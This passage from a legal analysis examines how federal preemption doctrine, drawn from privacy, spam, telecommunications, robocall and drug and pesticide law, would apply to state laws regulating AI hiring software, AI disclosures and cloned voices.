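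States could avoid much of the dispute by regulating decisions instead of reports. The lawyer quoted by Fierce Healthcare suggests barring lenders, landlords and employers from considering medical debt, whatever the report contains. The same approach would work under a federal AI clause that preempts only state rules on development, since a state could tell employers what they may do with a score without telling the vendor how to build the model. The FCRA may also apply to AI directly. Job applicants have sued, arguing that hiring scores are consumer reports.

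### The spam ceiling and its exception

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 preempts any state law that "expressly regulates" the sending of commercial e-mail, but it spares the parts of such a law that prohibit "falsity or deception" in those messages. It also leaves in place state laws that are not specific to e-mail, such as contract and tort law.

The first major case arose from eleven e-mails advertising cruises. The messages said that the recipient had signed up for them, which was allegedly false, and they came from an address the sender no longer used. But they included the sender's name, a toll-free number and a way to unsubscribe. Mark Mumma, whose company received them, threatened to seek at least $150,000 under federal and state law unless the sender's parent company paid him $6,250. His company later claimed damages under an Oklahoma law against misleading e-mail.

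In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics, Inc.* (2006), the Fourth Circuit accepted that "falsity" could mean any untrue statement, but it limited the exception to the kind of wrongful conduct that tort law traditionally covers, such as deceit. The federal act punishes only *materially* false headers. If Oklahoma could punish every small error, cautious businesses would have to follow its rule nationwide, and the exception would defeat the ceiling.

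In *Gordon v. Virtumundo, Inc.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit took the same view of a Washington law against obscuring who had sent an e-mail. James Gordon, who made his living from spam lawsuits, sued over advertisements from addresses such as CriminalJustice@vm-mail.com, which did not name the marketing company, Virtumundo. He admitted that he had not been misled and that a public database linked the address to the company. The court held that requiring the company's name in the address would impose a labelling rule, which the federal act preempted. Washington's general consumer protection law was not preempted, but Gordon could not use it because nobody had deceived him. In a later case, available on FindLaw, the Ninth Circuit followed *Gordon* and dismissed a claim under California law over e-mails that used LinkedIn's domain name.

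These rulings look more vulnerable since *Montgomery*, the 2026 trucking case in which the Supreme Court applied an exception's ordinary meaning despite a similar warning. But "falsity" has two ordinary meanings, and the word "materially" elsewhere in the act supports the narrower one, so a court could still reach the same result by relying mainly on the text.

A similar clause for AI would put narrow state statutes at risk of preemption, because a law that names AI voice copies or hiring software regulates AI expressly, while a general ban on discrimination does not. The exception would save a state law against passing off a cloned voice as the real singer. It probably would not save a rule requiring the singer's consent to a copy clearly labelled as artificial, because such a copy deceives nobody.

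### "Inconsistent" law and children's privacy

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites aimed at children under 13 to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information. States may not impose liability "inconsistent with the treatment of those activities or actions" under the Act. Only government bodies can enforce COPPA. In 2019 Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle claims by the FTC (2023) and New York.

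Children from several states then sued Google and the owners of popular YouTube channels for tracking them without their parents' consent. They brought only state-law claims, including invasion of privacy and unfair business practices, though both sides agreed that the alleged conduct would also violate COPPA. Google argued that "treatment" included the method of enforcement, and that private lawsuits were therefore inconsistent with COPPA, which did not allow them.

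In *Jones v. Google, LLC* (2023), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the children. The court reasoned that state laws are not inconsistent with the federal rules if they supplement them or require the same thing, and that Google's reading would have preempted every state claim about children's online privacy. It also saw little sense in supposing that Congress had allowed consistent state laws but banned all state remedies for breaking them. The FTC agreed when the court asked for its opinion.

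The ruling gives the strongest support to state claims that match COPPA. The court's remarks about laws that supplement federal rules suggest that stricter state duties could also survive, but the case did not involve any.

The presumption against preemption made little difference in these cases. The judges in both spam cases recited it but still ruled against the state laws. In *Jones*, the court assumed that the presumption did not apply and still ruled for the state claims. An AI bill that saved "consistent" state law would protect the states far more reliably than the presumption does.

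### The SECURE Data Act and automated decisions

The SECURE Data Act, H.R. 8413, would set general privacy rules for the whole country. Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced it on April 22, 2026. Consumers could see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of targeted advertising, data sales and profiling (Bateman, 2026, *US SECURE Data Act*). The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law after giving companies 45 days to fix a violation, but individuals could not sue. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will expire with the current Congress in January unless it passes first.

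Section 15 of the SECURE Data Act would bar any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", as quoted by Langworthy Watch (2026), a site that follows one of the bill's cosponsors. According to IAPP's *SECURE Data Act*, this would probably preempt state consumer privacy laws and data-broker registries, and possibly some industry-specific laws. The section may also override many state-law claims over data breaches, according to Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act*.

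The bill matters for AI because it includes a right to opt out of profiling. Profiling, as state privacy laws use the term, means using automated processing to evaluate or predict things about a person, which is what much hiring and insurance software does. California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making give people notice and often a right to opt out, so section 15 would almost certainly preempt them. Colorado's SB 26-189 requires companies to inform people affected by such decisions, and the state could defend it as a law about fair treatment, not data. But if judges read "relates to" as broadly as they do in the airline statute, a company challenging the law would have the better argument, because a notice about automated scoring has an obvious connection with a right to refuse it.

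A state rule requiring bias audits of hiring software has a better chance of surviving. The Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency* notes that California's privacy law is unusual in covering employees and job applicants. If the federal bill leaves those groups out, as most state privacy laws do, a state could argue that its audit rule does not relate to the bill's provisions. An employer might still argue that an audit restricts profiling, so the state could not be confident of winning.

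Every right that Congress adds to the SECURE Data Act increases the number of state laws that relate to it, so a weak federal opt-out could displace a stronger state right to an explanation or an appeal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* finds the bill closest to narrower state laws, such as those of Kentucky and Utah. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* defends strong preemption as the solution to a confusing patchwork of state laws. EPIC's *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* argues that weak rules with broad preemption are worse than no federal law. That claim is too sweeping for people in states without a privacy law, who would gain from the bill, but it is persuasive for Californians, who would lose specific protections against automated decisions.

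A savings clause in a separate AI statute might not preserve those protections. California defended its affiliate-sharing rule partly with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 banking statute that lets states set stricter protections for customers' privacy. The Ninth Circuit held in 2005 that the banking statute could not limit preemption under the FCRA, particularly because it expressly left the FCRA unchanged. By the same logic, the FRONTIER Act could leave states free to regulate the use of AI while the SECURE Data Act took much of that freedom away. To prevent this, Congress would need to write the exception into the privacy bill too.

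### A tenant-screening law under each clause

Suppose a federal AI statute requires landlords to tell applicants when software has scored them, but gives applicants no right to sue. A state law requires the same notice, lets applicants sue if they don't receive it, and gives rejected applicants the right to have a person review the decision. How much of the state law survived would depend on which preemption clause Congress copied from privacy law.

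| Source of the clause | Notice and right to sue | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Survive | Survives, as a stricter protection |
| FCRA, as the First Circuit reads it | Preempted, because Congress regulated notices | Survives, because Congress did not regulate reviews |
| FCRA, as the CFPB reads it | Preempted | Preempted if the clause describes its subject as tenant screening |
| CAN-SPAM | Preempted | Preempted |
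| COPPA | Survive | Probably survives, as a supplement |
| SECURE Data Act | Preempted | Probably preempted |

The credit-reporting and spam clauses can displace a state duty even if it matches the federal one, along with the applicant's right to sue under it. A ceiling that forbids only requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones leaves matching state duties in place. The FRONTIER Act's July text bars "new" obligations, so a state that copied the federal duties could argue that it had added nothing new and could enforce them itself.

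*Frey* is encouraging for states facing a list like the FRONTIER Act's because it ties preemption to what Congress regulated. It would help them much less against a bare moratorium. The First Circuit stressed that preemption usually protects federal rules from interference, and it used the content of those rules to decide how far the clause reached. A bare moratorium has no such rules, so judges would have only its general wording to interpret.

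The spam cases also rely on a practical problem that many AI laws do not raise. Congress found that an e-mail address does not show where its owner lives, so senders could not tell which state's law applied. An employer knows where a job is, and an insurer knows which state's policy it is selling, so both can follow local rules. A developer training one model for the whole country is more like the sender of a mass e-mail, so the case for a uniform rule is stronger for development laws than for deployment laws.

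## What telecommunications law shows about agency power

The privacy cases were mostly about what Congress had written, while telecommunications law shows what happens when a federal agency tries to displace state law on its own initiative. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio, cable and satellite services, has tried this repeatedly, and Executive Order 14365 asks it to consider doing so for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Stepping In* (2025) describes the Communications Act of 1934 as a dual system of federal and state regulation, so the FCC does not have sole control over communications.

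### Power to regulate comes first

The leading case began as a dispute over accounting. Telephone companies recover the cost of their equipment from customers over time, so a company that writes off its equipment faster can charge higher rates now. In the early 1980s the FCC changed the write-off rules to encourage competition. It then ordered the states to use its methods even when setting rates for in-state calls.

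In *Louisiana Public Service Comm'n v. FCC* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5 to 2 for the states. Section 152(b) of the Communications Act denies the FCC jurisdiction over charges and practices for service within a state, and the Court read this to include the depreciation of telephone equipment. The FCC argued that state accounting rules could undermine national policy because the same equipment carries local and long-distance calls. The Court answered that an agency can preempt state law only when it acts "within the scope of its congressionally delegated authority". Otherwise, an agency could expand its own powers by announcing a policy that required them.

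An agency that does have authority can sometimes preempt state law by choosing not to regulate. *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978) concerned Washington State's ban on large oil tankers in Puget Sound. Congress had given the Secretary of Transportation power over the size and speed of ships there, and the Secretary had decided against such a ban. The Supreme Court held that this decision prevented the state from imposing one. Companies fighting state internet rules later relied on *Ray*, while the states relied on *Louisiana*.

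### The net-neutrality cases

Net-neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, or favouring those that pay. The FCC's power to impose such rules depends on how the Communications Act classifies broadband.

If broadband is a "telecommunications service" under Title II of the Act, the FCC can regulate providers much as it regulates telephone companies. It can also decline to apply a Title II duty it finds unnecessary, and the states may not then apply that duty either. If broadband is an "information service" under Title I, the FCC has only "ancillary" authority, which lets it make rules it needs to carry out another duty Congress has given it.

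The FCC put broadband under Title II in 2015 and adopted net-neutrality rules. In 2018, under new leadership, it moved broadband back to Title I and repealed the rules. It also issued a "Preemption Directive" that barred states from bringing back the repealed rules or adopting stricter ones. Providers would then have faced no federal or state net-neutrality rules.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the reclassification in 2019 but struck down the directive. According to Justia's *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019), the FCC had not shown any legal authority for the directive. The agency could not rely on Title II, because it had just taken broadband out of Title II. The law firm Wiley's *Federal Appeals Court Upholds Internet Reclassification Remands Specific Issues to FCC* adds that the FCC had not claimed ancillary authority for the directive in its order or its briefs.

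The court also refused to treat the directive as ordinary conflict preemption, because the directive barred state laws before any judge could compare them with federal law. But providers could still argue that a particular state law conflicted with the 2018 order, as Arnold & Porter's *FCC Internet Deregulation Survives Court Challenge* (2019) points out.

They made that argument against California's SB 822, which restored the 2015 rules for customers in the state. The Ninth Circuit rejected it in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022). The Secretary of Transportation in *Ray* had kept the power to ban large tankers, but the FCC had given up its power to impose net neutrality. The FCC's preference for light regulation therefore did not bind the states.

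When the FCC repealed its net-neutrality rules, it still required providers to disclose whether they block, slow or favour traffic. The providers also argued that this federal disclosure rule barred any further state regulation, an argument that bears directly on AI. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, and California continues to enforce both its conduct rules and its own disclosure rule.

New York went further and regulated prices. A 2021 law requires providers to offer low-income households broadband for no more than $15 a month, or $20 for faster service. A trial judge blocked the law, but the Second Circuit reversed that decision 2 to 1 in *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024).

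The providers first argued for field preemption, claiming that federal law alone governs rates for interstate communications. The court found that at least ten states had regulated cable television prices when cable, like broadband now, was only lightly regulated under Title I. Congress expressly restricted state control of cable rates in 1984, which it would not have needed to do if federal law already occupied the field. The conflict preemption argument failed for the same reason as in California. The FCC had no power to set broadband prices under Title I, so it could not stop New York from setting them.

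The Second Circuit noted that several of the companies' trade groups had lobbied for the Title I classification because it would stop the FCC from regulating them. AI companies face the same trade-off. If they persuade the federal government not to give any agency power over AI, no agency will be able to protect them from state laws, and only Congress could.

In practice, these rulings may let one state defeat the federal decision to deregulate, because internet traffic constantly crosses state lines and a provider may find it cheaper to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. One of the three judges in *Mozilla* dissented on preemption partly for this reason. But the shared telephone equipment in *Louisiana* raised the same problem, and the Supreme Court left it to Congress to solve.

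### When a policy of not regulating was enough

The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, took the opposite view in *Charter Advanced Servs. (MN), LLC v. Lange* (2018). Charter sold telephone service over its cable network. It moved its telephone customers to a new affiliate to reduce its obligations under state law, and Minnesota's regulators objected.

The Eighth Circuit held 2 to 1 that Charter offered an information service because its equipment converted calls between internet data and the format that older telephone networks use. That classification decided the case because, as the court said, quoting its own 2007 decision, "any state regulation of an information service conflicts with the federal policy of nonregulation".

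The 2007 decision only weakly supports such a broad rule. Savage, Halm and Sloan (2007) explain in *U.S. Court of Appeals Affirms FCC Order Preempting State Regulation* that the case involved an FCC order preempting Minnesota's regulation of Vonage, an internet telephone company. The FCC had issued no such order in *Lange*. It had been considering how to classify internet telephony since 2004 and told the court that it still had not decided. The Eighth Circuit therefore let a general policy displace state law even though the agency had never applied that policy to Charter's kind of service.

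The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in October 2019, as Next TV's *Supremes Deny Appeal of Charter VoIP Decision* reported. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, agreed that the case was a poor one to take but doubted that a federal policy of nonregulation is "law" under the Supremacy Clause. The Court's 2026 decision in *Hencely*, the military-contractor case, makes *Lange* look even weaker.

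*Lange* is nevertheless the best telecommunications precedent for an AI company, because the company can rely on it without any action by the FCC. The Communications Act defines an information service as offering a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" or otherwise handling information via telecommunications. An online chatbot fits that definition well. A company sued in Minnesota could argue that the state may not regulate its chatbot at all.

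That argument would also bar states from applying consumer and privacy laws to online shops, dating sites and tax software, which store and process information over the internet too. States routinely apply those laws to them. A judge in the Eighth Circuit could reasonably confine *Lange* to the utility-style regulation that Minnesota had tried to impose on a telephone service, and courts elsewhere have little reason to follow the decision.

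### The Sixth Circuit and the end of deference

For years the classification of broadband changed with the party in the White House, because courts deferred to the FCC's reading of an unclear statute, the Communications Act. In 2024 the FCC moved broadband back to Title II of the Act, but the Sixth Circuit set that order aside in January 2025. The Supreme Court had ended this kind of deference six months earlier in *Loper Bright*, so the judges interpreted the Act themselves and concluded that broadband is an information service.

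The ruling mostly helps the states. Unless Congress or the Supreme Court intervenes, a future FCC can no longer return broadband to Title II and then stop states from applying the Title II duties by declining to apply them itself. The FCC could have used that power to displace the California and New York laws.

But the ruling also gives providers a new argument. If Congress placed broadband in the lightly regulated category, then light regulation is Congress's policy, not just the FCC's, and Congress can preempt state law. This argument is stronger than the one that failed in *Mozilla*, but the Ninth and Second Circuits have largely answered it. The provisions that exempt information services from telephone-style duties limit the FCC and do not mention the states. The Second Circuit accepted that Congress may leave a subject with neither federal nor state rules, but it quoted a Supreme Court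 warning that such a vacuum cannot "be created subtly".

The end of judicial deference to agencies matters even more for AI, because the FCC would have to stretch an old statute to claim power over it. The Supreme Court weakened the FCC's position again in June 2025, when it held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial judges in private lawsuits need not follow the agency's interpretation of the federal robocall statute.

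### Robocalls and AI voices

That statute, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, gives the FCC its clearest authority over AI. With some exceptions, it forbids calling mobile phones with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed. Congress also exempted the statute from section 152(b), so the FCC can regulate robocalls within a single state, a power it lacked over telephone depreciation.

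In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice suggested they skip the state's primary. The following month the FCC ruled that AI-made voices are "artificial" under the 1991 statute, so callers need consent to use them. After *McLaughlin*, a trial judge could disagree, but this is unlikely because a computer-made voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

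The robocall statute sets minimum requirements for calls within a state. Its savings clause protects state laws that impose "more restrictive intrastate requirements" on artificial voices or prohibit them. California, for example, requires callers to disclose at the start of a recorded message that it uses an AI-made voice. The federal statute preserves that requirement for calls within California, even though the FCC's 2024 ruling doesn't require such a disclosure.

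The savings clause does not clearly protect state rules on calls from other states. In 2003 the FCC said that stricter state rules on interstate telemarketing would almost certainly be preempted. Ten years later, in *Patriotic Veterans v. Indiana*, the Seventh Circuit let Indiana enforce its robocall law against an Illinois group that wanted to make automated political calls to Indiana residents. The court reasoned that a savings clause does not preempt a kind of state law merely by leaving it out. The *James* court later cited this decision as proof that states may regulate interstate communications.

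The FCC may soon test how much protection the savings clause gives. Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reported on October 7 that the agency was taking comments on a waiver requested by the Club for Growth, a conservative group. The waiver would let political organisations make unsolicited calls to mobile phones with artificial voices, including AI-generated ones. The group argues that the current rules restrict speech and that automated calls would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. Critics quoted by Swenson expect more deceptive calls.

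A waiver would lift the federal restriction but would not by itself legalise the calls in every state. The savings clause protects stricter state laws against the FCC's regulations as well as the statute, so Indiana could still restrict calls made within its borders. A campaign calling from another state would have a stronger argument that the waiver preempts Indiana's law, although *Patriotic Veterans* would count against it.

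The savings clause has one exception that could help the FCC. It does not protect state laws from the technical and procedural standards that Congress told the agency to write for automated calls, such as the rule that a recorded message must identify the caller. If the FCC added an AI disclosure requirement to those standards, it could plausibly claim to preempt California's version, but the federal rule would cover only telephone calls.

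### What the FCC has done about state AI laws

In September 2025, before the executive order, FCC chairman Brendan Carr suggested that the agency could preempt state AI laws under two sections of the Communications Act, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). Section 253 bars state laws that prohibit a company from providing a telecommunications service, or have that effect. Section 332 concerns mobile services.

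That month, in a wider inquiry into what slows the building of wired networks, the FCC asked whether state or local laws that govern or limit the use of AI might prevent companies from providing telecommunications services. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Communications Commission opened consultation on provisions concerning preemption* dates the comment period from November 17 to December 17. Such an inquiry collects information and cannot itself preempt any law.

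PYMNTS reported that industry groups urged the FCC to read section 253 as authority for broad preemption of state AI requirements. In reply, 23 attorneys general listed state laws on subjects such as AI in rent-setting, consumer scams and automated decisions, and argued that none was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks", as quoted in Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*.

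Section 6 of the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) separately directs the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on a possible national standard for what developers must report and disclose about their AI models. The standard would override state laws that conflict with it. Asked about preemption after the order was signed, Carr said the FCC would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop.

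There is no sign that it has done so. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast listed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year, and none were by the FCC. The order gives the chairman 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes its list of objectionable state laws, so if Commerce never published the list, the 90 days have not started. Carr could start without the list, but the agency would still have to find a statute that gives it power over AI models.

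### Whether the FCC could preempt an AI disclosure law

A federal disclosure standard would target laws like California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Suppose the FCC adopted a shorter national disclosure form for AI models and declared AB 2013 preempted.

Section 253 would not support the FCC's declaration. AB 2013 does not stop anyone from providing a telecommunications service, and after the Sixth Circuit's ruling, broadband is not such a service. The FCC's best argument is its long-held, looser reading that the section covers state laws that "materially inhibit" a company from competing. That test might cover a state law that made telephone companies get approval before using AI to route calls or detect faults. But merely raising a carrier's costs cannot be enough, or section 253 would also preempt state minimum wage laws. The section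 also preserves state rules that protect consumers, provided they are necessary and treat competitors alike.

**Section 332** is no better a basis for preempting state laws that require summaries of training data. It covers mobile services, and such a summary is not one. Even for mobile carriers, it bars states only from regulating rates and market entry, and it expressly leaves them free to regulate other terms of service.

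The FCC might rely instead on its **ancillary authority**, pointing out that the courts upheld its disclosure rule for broadband providers. But that rule rested on a specific statute about barriers to entry in communications markets, and it applied to companies that carry internet traffic, which AI developers mostly do not do. In 2005 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected an FCC rule that would have required digital televisions to recognise an anti-copying signal, because the rule governed what televisions did after they received the broadcast. An AI model likewise processes a user's question after the network has delivered it.

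Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* relies on that 2005 decision but goes further, arguing that AI systems people use over broadband are not even information services. The consumer group reasons that broadband is no longer a telecommunications service, so these systems are not offered "via telecommunications." But the Supreme Court said in 2005 that all information services use telecommunications to reach their customers, even when the company offers no separate telecommunications service. The group's broader argument is also unnecessary, because the FCC loses even if AI is an information service, the category the agency has the least power to regulate.

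AB 2013 might survive even if a court found that the FCC had some authority to require the federal form. The executive order calls for a standard that preempts "conflicting" state laws, and these requirements may not conflict, since a developer could publish both the federal form and the California summary. The FCC would have to show that Congress let it set a maximum for disclosure as well as a minimum. In *ACA Connects*, the broadband companies could not show that Congress had given the FCC this power even over the industry it was created to regulate.

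## What drug and product-safety law shows about federal approval

The FCC would struggle to displace state AI laws because Congress has given it little power over AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, has ample power over medicines, and must approve a new drug and the exact text of its label before anyone may sell it. Patients injured by approved drugs still sue under state law, arguing that the label needed a stronger warning. Patients with very similar injuries have won some of these cases and lost others, depending on what federal law let the company change and what the agency had decided.

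AI companies could try a similar defence. If Congress required audits or safety reviews, a developer sued under state law could argue that it had already met the federal standard.

### Brand-name and generic drugs

In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, directly into her vein, a method called IV push. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm. Giving Phenergan through a drip almost eliminates this danger. The label warned of gangrene and amputation but not of the specific risk of IV push, and a jury awarded Levine $7.4 million.

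The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that it could not have strengthened the warning without breaking federal law, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument 6 to 3 in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). An FDA regulation let brand-name manufacturers add a stronger warning immediately and seek approval afterwards. Wyeth had reason to add one, since at least 20 earlier Phenergan injections had led to amputations. The FDA could still have rejected the new wording, but the Court required "clear evidence" that it would have done so, and Wyeth had none. The trial judge had found that neither the company nor the agency gave the choice between IV push and a drip "more than passing attention".

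Wyeth also claimed obstacle conflict, arguing that Congress wanted the FDA's experts, not juries, to balance a drug's risks and benefits. It relied on the preamble to a 2006 regulation, which called the FDA's label approvals both a floor and a ceiling. The Court gave the preamble no weight because the FDA had announced in 2000 that the regulation would not preempt state law, then changed its position without inviting comments. Congress had also enacted a preemption clause for medical devices in 1976 but never one for prescription drugs.

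The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy avoids one of these faults because the agency invited comments on it. But like the FDA's preamble, it is an agency's opinion about preemption, not a binding rule. Justice Breyer wrote separately in *Wyeth* that the FDA might preempt state law by adopting specific regulations that made a label's warnings a ceiling.

Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy lost a similar case two years later. Their doctors prescribed Reglan, a drug for digestive problems, and their pharmacists supplied a generic version. After taking it for several years, both women developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder. Studies had found the condition in up to 29 percent of patients who took the drug for that long. The women argued that the label understated the risk.

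In *PLIVA, Inc., et al. v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected patients' claims against generic drug manufacturers by 5 votes to 4. A 1984 statute lets these manufacturers skip costly clinical trials by showing that their drug is equivalent to an approved one. Their label must match the brand-name label, so they could not add a warning on their own, as the brand-name manufacturer Wyeth could. The FDA said they should have asked it to work with the brand-name manufacturer on a new label. Justice Thomas answered that state law required a safer label, and asking for help would not have met that requirement. He held that an impossibility conflict exists when a company cannot meet its state duty without a federal agency's "special permission and assistance".

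Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the manufacturers had never asked the FDA for a better label, so they had shown only that getting one might have been impossible. The majority admitted that its distinction between brand-name and generic drugs "makes little sense" from the patients' point of view. If the pharmacists had supplied brand-name Reglan, the women could have sued as Levine did. The ruling applied to generics, which made up about 75 percent of prescriptions dispensed in the United States at the time.

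Karen Bartlett tried to avoid the labelling problem by suing over a generic drug's design. She had taken sulindac, a painkiller, and developed a skin disease that left her severely disfigured and nearly blind, according to Faegre Drinker (2013), a law firm. A jury found the drug unreasonably dangerous and awarded her $21 million. The Supreme Court reversed the award 5 to 4 in *Mut. Pharm. Co. v. Bartlett* (2013). According to SCOTUSblog's *Details*, the manufacturer could have avoided liability only by changing the drug's composition or its label, and federal law prohibited both. The Court refused to treat leaving the market as a way to obey both state and federal law.

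Businesses that use AI often cannot change the product, but their position differs from that of generic drug manufacturers, which federal law prohibited from changing their labels. An employer that licenses hiring software usually has no access to the underlying model, so it might compare itself to those manufacturers when a state requires less biased results. But only a contract or a lack of technical access stops the employer from changing the model, and no federal rule prevents it from demanding a better tool or switching vendors.

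### Proving that the agency would have refused

*Wyeth* left open what counts as clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a warning. That question arose over Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), the original 1995 label did not warn of unusual thigh-bone fractures, and in 2008 Merck asked the FDA for permission to mention them.

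The FDA let Merck list such fractures among the drug's adverse reactions but rejected a longer warning that called them "stress fractures". Merck argued that this showed the agency would have refused any stronger warning. Hundreds of injured patients replied that the FDA had objected only to misleading wording, and that Merck could have proposed a better version.

The Supreme Court set a demanding test without deciding who was right about Fosamax. Under the holding quoted in SCOTUSblog's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht*, a manufacturer must show that it "fully informed the FDA of the justifications for the warning" and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve adding that warning to the label. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has proved this.

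In *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed to send the case back, but Roberts, Alito and Kavanaugh did not join the main opinion. Thomas joined it but would have gone further. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, quotes his view that Merck's defence should fail because no "agency action with the force of law" had prohibited the warning.

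An AI company would struggle to meet the *Albrecht* test. No federal agency approves the warnings on hiring software or general chatbots, so no agency can refuse one. A company could ask the FTC whether a state's bias notice was misleading, but an informal reply would not prohibit the notice. The company would need a binding agency decision about that particular warning, made after the agency had the relevant facts.

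### Medical devices

The 1976 preemption clause for medical devices bars state requirements that concern matters such as a device's safety or effectiveness and are "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements that apply to it. If federal law already imposes a requirement on the device, a state duty to do more is an additional requirement, even if the manufacturer could easily meet it. An injured patient therefore cannot win merely by showing that the manufacturer was free to add a warning.

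The Supreme Court has reached opposite results under this clause in two cases against the same company, Medtronic. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) arose after the wire connecting Lora Lohr's pacemaker to her heart failed and she needed emergency surgery. Medtronic had used 510(k) clearance, a shorter process than full FDA approval, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. At the time, the FDA spent an average of about 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a full approval.

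The Court let Lohr's claims proceed. The FDA had considered whether the pacemaker was similar to older devices, but had not decided whether its design was safe. Federal rules on labelling and manufacturing were general and covered almost every device. Five justices held that such rules did not displace state duties of care, while four would have held that they preempted some of the claims.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The FDA had fully approved the catheter after reviewing its safety, effectiveness and label, and Medtronic could not make changes affecting safety without the agency's permission. The Supreme Court held 8 to 1 that the approval imposed federal requirements on the catheter and preempted Riegel's claims over its design, manufacture and labelling.

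Riegel argued that the duty of care applied to all products and so was not a requirement aimed at devices. The Court answered that the clause made no exception for general duties. An AI statute with the same clause could therefore displace ordinary negligence claims too, unless it exempted generally applicable laws as the FRONTIER Act does.

### Roundup and the meaning of a federal "requirement"

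John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Roundup's label carried no cancer warning. The Supreme Court overturned the award in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the 7–2 decision mentioned earlier. The federal pesticide statute bars state labelling requirements that add to or differ from the federal ones. Both sides accepted that a duty to warn under state tort law is a labelling requirement, but they disagreed about what federal law required.

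Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion began with registration, the federal approval that a pesticide needs before sale. Before registering a pesticide, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must determine that the label contains every warning necessary to protect health. EPA regulations require the manufacturer to use the approved label until the agency approves or orders a change. Since 1991 the EPA had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer. The approved label, which had no cancer warning, was therefore a federal requirement, and Missouri was demanding an addition to it.

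Durnell argued that Missouri law merely paralleled federal law. The federal statute forbids selling a "misbranded" pesticide, including one whose label lacks necessary and adequate warnings, and Missouri also requires adequate warnings. Kavanaugh replied that this compared the two laws at "far too high a level of generality". If a shared aim of adequate warnings were enough, a jury in each state could decide which warnings were adequate, and labels would lose the uniformity that Congress wanted. He added that *Riegel* had already treated approval as a requirement under a nearly identical clause.

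Durnell also relied on a provision under which a pesticide's registration is no defence to "any offense" under the pesticide statute. Kavanaugh read it as covering only the EPA's own enforcement actions. The federal government had told the Court that the EPA does not bring misbranding cases against companies for using labels the agency had approved.

Justice Jackson's dissent, which Justice Gorsuch joined, cited a Roundup label that the EPA approved in 1999 with no warning that the product could leak. The agency soon decided that the missing warning made the product misbranded, and it fined Monsanto. Jackson reasoned that an approved label cannot settle what the law requires if the label itself can break the law. The statute treats registration only as initial evidence of compliance, which other evidence can overcome. A state claim that enforced the same ban on misbranding would then add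 nothing to federal law.

She also found at least six occasions on which the EPA had let manufacturers add cancer warnings for particular states without prior approval. The majority disputed that Monsanto could have done this, but said it would make no difference because the EPA had not required a cancer warning, so a state that did was adding a requirement. The express clause helped Monsanto more on this point than the impossibility argument had helped Wyeth, which lost because it was free to strengthen its label.

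Jackson's leak example is hard to reconcile with the idea that using an approved label cannot be misbranding. The majority's reading better accounts for the practical position of a manufacturer that must use a particular label now, even if the agency might later change its mind. Regardless, lower courts must follow the majority's reading, which makes specific federal approvals more valuable to companies.

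Justice Thomas joined the majority but doubted whether much of the statute was constitutional. The Supremacy Clause refers to federal "Laws", and he questioned whether an agency's decision, which Congress has not passed and the president has not signed, can count as one. No other justice joined his opinion. If the Court adopted his view, it could weaken preemption by any future AI agency. But Thomas accepted that state law should probably not force companies to disobey binding federal regulations.

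### How far the ruling reaches

What a federal agency reviewed matters as much as the legal force of its decision. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), Texas farmers alleged that a pesticide had stunted their crops. The EPA had not reviewed whether the product worked, and the Supreme Court held that federal pesticide law did not automatically bar the farmers' labelling claims. Kavanaugh distinguished *Bates* because the EPA does review safety warnings. Jackson replied that *Bates* had not depended on that difference.

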